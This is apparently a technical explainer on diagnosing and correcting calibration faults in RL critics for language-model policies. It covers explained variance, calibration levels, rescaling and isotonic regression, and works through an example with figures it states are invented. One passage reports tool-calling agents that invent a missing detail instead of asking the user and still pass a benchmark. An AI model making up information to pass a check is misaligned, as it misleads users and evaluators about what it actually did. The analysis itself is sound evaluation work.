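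A useless critic can therefore look good in such a log. Suppose it assigns each 500-token response a random value, with a standard deviation of 0.14, and repeats that value at every token. If half the responses succeed, its explained variance is about 0.77 against these returns but −0.08 against the final rewards. The difference between the logged average value and average return can also hide most of an offset. If every estimate were 0.2 too high, the two averages would differ by only 0.008. A researcher compiling a list of calibration faults should recompute all these figures from final rewards.

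A policy can have calibration faults even when its score is good. In *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), one method's explained variance was above 0.95 late in each run, after the reward had collapsed. An earlier example showed that a critic that never changes its estimate within a response can have an explained variance of 0.64. A higher explained variance therefore does not necessarily make the difference between two of the critic's estimates more trustworthy, although *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains models to use tools, argues that it does.

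### Levels of calibration in medicine

Medical statisticians grade risk models by four levels of calibration, which Ben Van Calster and colleagues set out in *Calibration*:

- *Mean calibration*: the average prediction equals the overall event rate.
- *Weak calibration*: the predictions are also neither too extreme nor too moderate on average.
- *Moderate calibration*: at every prediction p, the event rate is p. This is the usual definition of calibration.
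- *Strong calibration*: the prediction is right for every combination of patient characteristics.

*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* notes that each level implies the ones before it. Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration utopian. For a critic, strong calibration would mean estimating the exact value at every state, and Monte Carlo references can measure how close the critic comes.

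Testing can follow the order of the levels, from the average to the range to the full curve. *Calibration* cites a suggested minimum of 200 events and 200 non-events for a precise curve, and says that checking only the first two levels is defensible on smaller datasets. It advises against the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, partly because the p-value does not show the type or extent of the fault.

*Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* comes close to giving a list of calibration faults. It compares calibration across race, gender, hospital and type of insurance, with bootstrap intervals and a Bonferroni correction. But it uses only 100 bootstrap samples, so its smallest two-sided p-value above zero is about 0.02, too large to pass the corrected threshold for even three comparisons. It also describes a positive calibration intercept as overestimation,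 while Van Calster and colleagues describe a negative one that way. A list of faults should therefore state in words whether predictions are too high or too low.

### The action-class diagnostic

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, diagnose agents that call tools, such as programs for booking flights. They use "calibration" to mean choosing the right kind of action for the situation (calling a tool, asking the user a question, refusing or requesting confirmation), not calibrating probabilities.

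They compare two figures for each situation. *Gold Action Recall* (GAR) is the share of conversations in which the agent takes the right kind of action at least once. Accuracy is the share that the benchmark passes. If passing required the right kind of action, accuracy could never exceed GAR. These are results for two models with 8 billion parameters, from 200 conversations per situation:

| Situation | Right action | Qwen3-8B: GAR | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | xLAM-2-8b: GAR | xLAM-2-8b: accuracy |
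|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything available | Call a tool | 99.5% | 48.5% | 100% | 79.0% |
| Required detail missing | Ask | 84.0% | 36.0% | 19.5% | 65.5% |
| Required tool missing | Refuse | 40.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% | 73.5% |

When a detail was missing, xLAM passed at least 46% of the conversations without asking for it. The agent could make up the missing detail and still pass, because the benchmark supplied the real one on the next turn and then checked the state of the system. Qwen usually asked but often failed afterwards. The two models need different repairs, and overall accuracy would not show this.

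The difference between the two figures gives only a minimum. When a tool was missing, Qwen may have passed anywhere from 1% to 41% of the conversations without refusing. Counting those conversations directly would give the actual percentage. The diagnostic also requires someone to know the right action in advance. To check the mechanism, Zhao and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.7 label 200 cases. The copies agreed almost completely, but they could share the same mistakes.

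A retest should cover the whole list of faults, because repairing one can cause another. In one attempted repair, when the agent made a suspicious call, a program withdrew it and told the agent not to call a tool on that turn. This raised one model's refusal rate by 36 percentage points when a tool was missing. But when six models were each tested in two situations with something missing, accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 cases, often because the program also blocked calls that the task needed.

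### Eight entries for a list

The table lists the test results that indicate each common fault. The last row describes the evidence rather than a fault, so that an inconclusive test isn't counted as a pass or a failure.

| Fault | Signature | Test that reveals it | Test that can miss it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | All predictions are too high, or too low, by the same amount | Average prediction against success rate | Correlation, AUROC, explained variance | Shift the predictions |
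| Exaggerated or compressed range | Predictions are too far apart or too close together | Calibration slope; explained variance against r² | Average prediction, AUROC | Rescaling |
| No ranking | The success rate is the same at every prediction | AUROC with a narrow interval around 0.5 | Average prediction; ECE if predictions stay near the success rate | Retraining, or better inputs |
| Reversed ranking in one domain | Higher predictions go with more failures there | AUROC for each domain | Pooled AUROC | Retraining with more data from that domain |
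| Flat values within a response | The success rate changes but the estimate does not | Changes in the estimate against changes in Monte Carlo references | Pooled correlation, explained variance, ECE | Retraining on a few well-separated states |
| Decay late in a response | Errors grow towards the end | Calibration test at each position | Test at an early state; pooled ECE | Retraining with more late states |
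| Drift after a policy update | Predictions fit the old policy but not the new one | The same test on new responses | Any test on stored responses | Refitting or retraining on new responses |
| Too little data to tell | The interval includes both no error and a harmful one | Width of the interval | p-value alone | Testing more prompts |

To test for flat values, *TPPO* compares the direction of the changes, while Li and colleagues compare their size. A critic with flat values can still pass a pooled calibration test if it always gives the policy's success rate on the problem.

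Errors in two subgroups can cancel in a pooled test. A researcher who does not know which subgroups to compare can draw what Lane calls a *grouping diagram*, which splits the cases in each bin of a reliability diagram into the two groups whose accuracy differs most.

Testing only some responses can also hide an offset. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of leaving out responses that reach the length limit. A critic trained only on finished responses learns the expected reward of an attempt that finishes. Suppose the policy finishes 60% of its attempts and gets 70% of those right, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The true value is 0.42, but the critic learns 0.70, and a calibration test on finished responses would not detect the offset.

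In one of Zhou and colleagues' coding experiments, leaving unfinished responses out of both the critic's and the policy's training drove their share towards 100%, while the reward for finished responses rose. Keeping the unfinished responses in the critic's training reduced the problem. Their full method, which includes two further changes, improved on PPO's best validation scores by 15%, 2% and 9% on three tasks. They show only one run per method and task, so the 2% gain could easily be chance.

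### Rescaling and isotonic regression

A researcher can often correct a finished estimator without retraining it. *Rescaling* changes the log-odds of each prediction p with two numbers, a and b:

log(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b · log(p/(1 − p))

She chooses the a and b that best fit the outcomes of a separate set of prompts. Changing a shifts all the predictions, and changing b spreads them out or draws them together. The fitted b is the calibration slope, so the same equation both tests the calibration and corrects it. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too moderate. The calibration intercept is the a that fits best when b is fixed at 1.

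*Calibration* describes a model for coronary artery disease that was tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The calibration intercept was −1.04, so the predicted odds were on average about 2.8 times too high. The calibration slope was 0.63, so the predictions were also too extreme. Re-estimating the model's coefficients on the Innsbruck patients improved both.

The predictor that gives 0.99 and 0.97 to states worth 0.6 and 0.4 can be corrected exactly by rescaling its log-odds with a = −2.92 and b = 0.72. The slope b is below 1, so the predictions are too far apart in log-odds, although they are much too close together as probabilities. When the offset a is large, whether the range is too wide or too narrow can depend on the scale, so the list should name the scale.

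Some versions fit a logistic curve to the probability instead of its log-odds. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that this spoils predictions that are already calibrated, because no such curve leaves them unchanged. The log-odds version leaves predictions unchanged when a = 0 and b = 1.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the success rate does not fall as the prediction rises. It sorts the cases by prediction and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher predictions have the lower success rate. Suppose five equal groups with predictions of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have success rates of 0.30, 0.45, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.75. The second and third rates are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.425, and leaves the others unchanged.

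Isotonic regression can correct irregular curves that a two-parameter correction cannot, but it needs more data. If the top group had only five cases and all succeeded, the method would replace the group's prediction of 0.9 with 1. It also cannot repair a reversed ranking. When the success rate falls steadily as predictions rise, it merges all the groups and gives every case the same value.

### A worked example

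The figures in this example are invented. A researcher tests a policy's critic on 785 prompts from three subjects. She samples one response per prompt, so the responses are independent. For each response, she records the critic's estimate after 100 tokens and grades the final answer.

| Subject | Responses | Average prediction | Success rate | sd(V) | r | r if calibrated, sd(V)/sd(G) | Explained variance |
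|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 300 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Programming | 200 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 | −0.21 | 0.30 | −0.22 |
| Science | 285 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| All | 785 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.30 | −0.01 |

The last row suggests a weak critic with a slight offset. The pooled correlation has a p-value below 0.001, which is evidence only that some association exists. The subjects need separate entries in the list.

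In algebra, the correlation matches that of a calibrated critic with the same range of predictions, and explained variance equals r², so the range is right. However, the average prediction is 0.10 too high. In programming, the average prediction is exactly right, but the AUROC is 0.38, so failures tend to get higher estimates than successes.

Before looking at the data, the researcher planned ten checks: offset, range and ranking in each subject, and changes within algebra responses. To allow for this many checks, she uses a p-value threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05.

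For the tenth check, she takes 60 of the algebra responses and runs 128 continuations from an early state and 128 from a late state in each. When the measured success rate changes between the two states, the critic's estimate changes by only 6% as much on average. A perfect critic would get about 94% rather than 100%, because the measured rates are noisy. The changes in the estimate still correlate with the measured changes (r = 0.36, p = 0.005), so this critic would have passed a test of correlation alone.

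### "r = 0.05, p = 0.4, therefore miscalibrated"

The science result has a correlation of 0.05 and a p-value of 0.4. The null hypothesis of this test is no association, so the large p-value means only that the data do not establish an association, not that the critic is miscalibrated.

Whether a correlation of 0.05 is too low depends on how much the predictions vary. Compare the science critic with another that has the same correlation and sample size but much more varied predictions:

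| | Science critic | Critic with varied predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with success | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 95% interval | −0.07 to 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.17 |
| p-value for no association | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Standard deviation of predictions | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Correlation if calibrated | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Explained variance | 0.00 | −0.24 |

The second critic is clearly miscalibrated, because 0.55 is far outside the interval. The p-value of 0.4 is not part of the evidence for this. The science critic's correlation is close to what we would expect from a calibrated critic. Its average prediction is also within 0.01 of the success rate, and the interval for the gap runs from −0.05 to 0.06.

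The science critic could still have no ability to rank responses. The researcher would need about 4,100 responses to reliably detect a true correlation of 0.04. Collecting that many may not be worthwhile, because predictions in such a narrow range would hardly separate good attempts from bad ones even if they were perfectly calibrated.

### The finished list and its retests

| Fault | Subgroup and independent responses | Effect size (95% interval) | Null hypothesis | p-value | Remedy and retest on new prompts |
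|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Constant offset | Algebra, 300 | Predictions 0.10 too high (0.05 to 0.15) | Predictions equal the true success rates | 0.00006 | Subtract 0.10. With 600 responses: 0.01 too high (−0.03 to 0.05). Closed. |
| 2. Reversed ranking | Programming, 200 | AUROC 0.38 (0.30 to 0.46) | AUROC is 0.5 | 0.003 | Retrain with more programming data. With 200 responses: 0.61 (0.53 to 0.69). Closed. |
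| 3. Flat values | Algebra, 60 | Estimate changes 6% as much as the success rate (2% to 10%) | Estimate changes as much as the success rate | far below 0.001 | Retrain on separated states. With 60 responses: 35% (25% to 45%). Open. |
| 4. Too little data to tell | Science, 285 | r = 0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17) | No association | 0.4 | No change to the critic. Needs about 4,100 responses. Open. |

The researcher closed the first entry because the whole unrounded interval lay within the tolerance of 0.05 she had set in advance. She used new prompts because she had chosen the correction to fit the old ones.

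The order of repairs depends on how the critic is used. If a program compares its estimates with a fixed cut-off, the offset in algebra comes first. If the critic only assigns credit during training, the flat values and reversed ranking are more urgent, because a constant offset largely cancels there.

Further training can reopen a closed entry. If the critic learned to remove its own offset in algebra, the correction of 0.10 would make every algebra prediction 0.10 too low. Retraining the critic for programming could also change its estimates for algebra. The researcher should therefore repeat all the checks after each substantial update, using new responses from the current policy. *Knowing When to Ask* measures explained variance on held-out attempts every 50 training steps, which is one possible schedule. Explained variance reached 0.60 after about 150 steps for its smaller model and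 about 100 for its larger one, so a single early check would have measured the two critics at different stages of learning.
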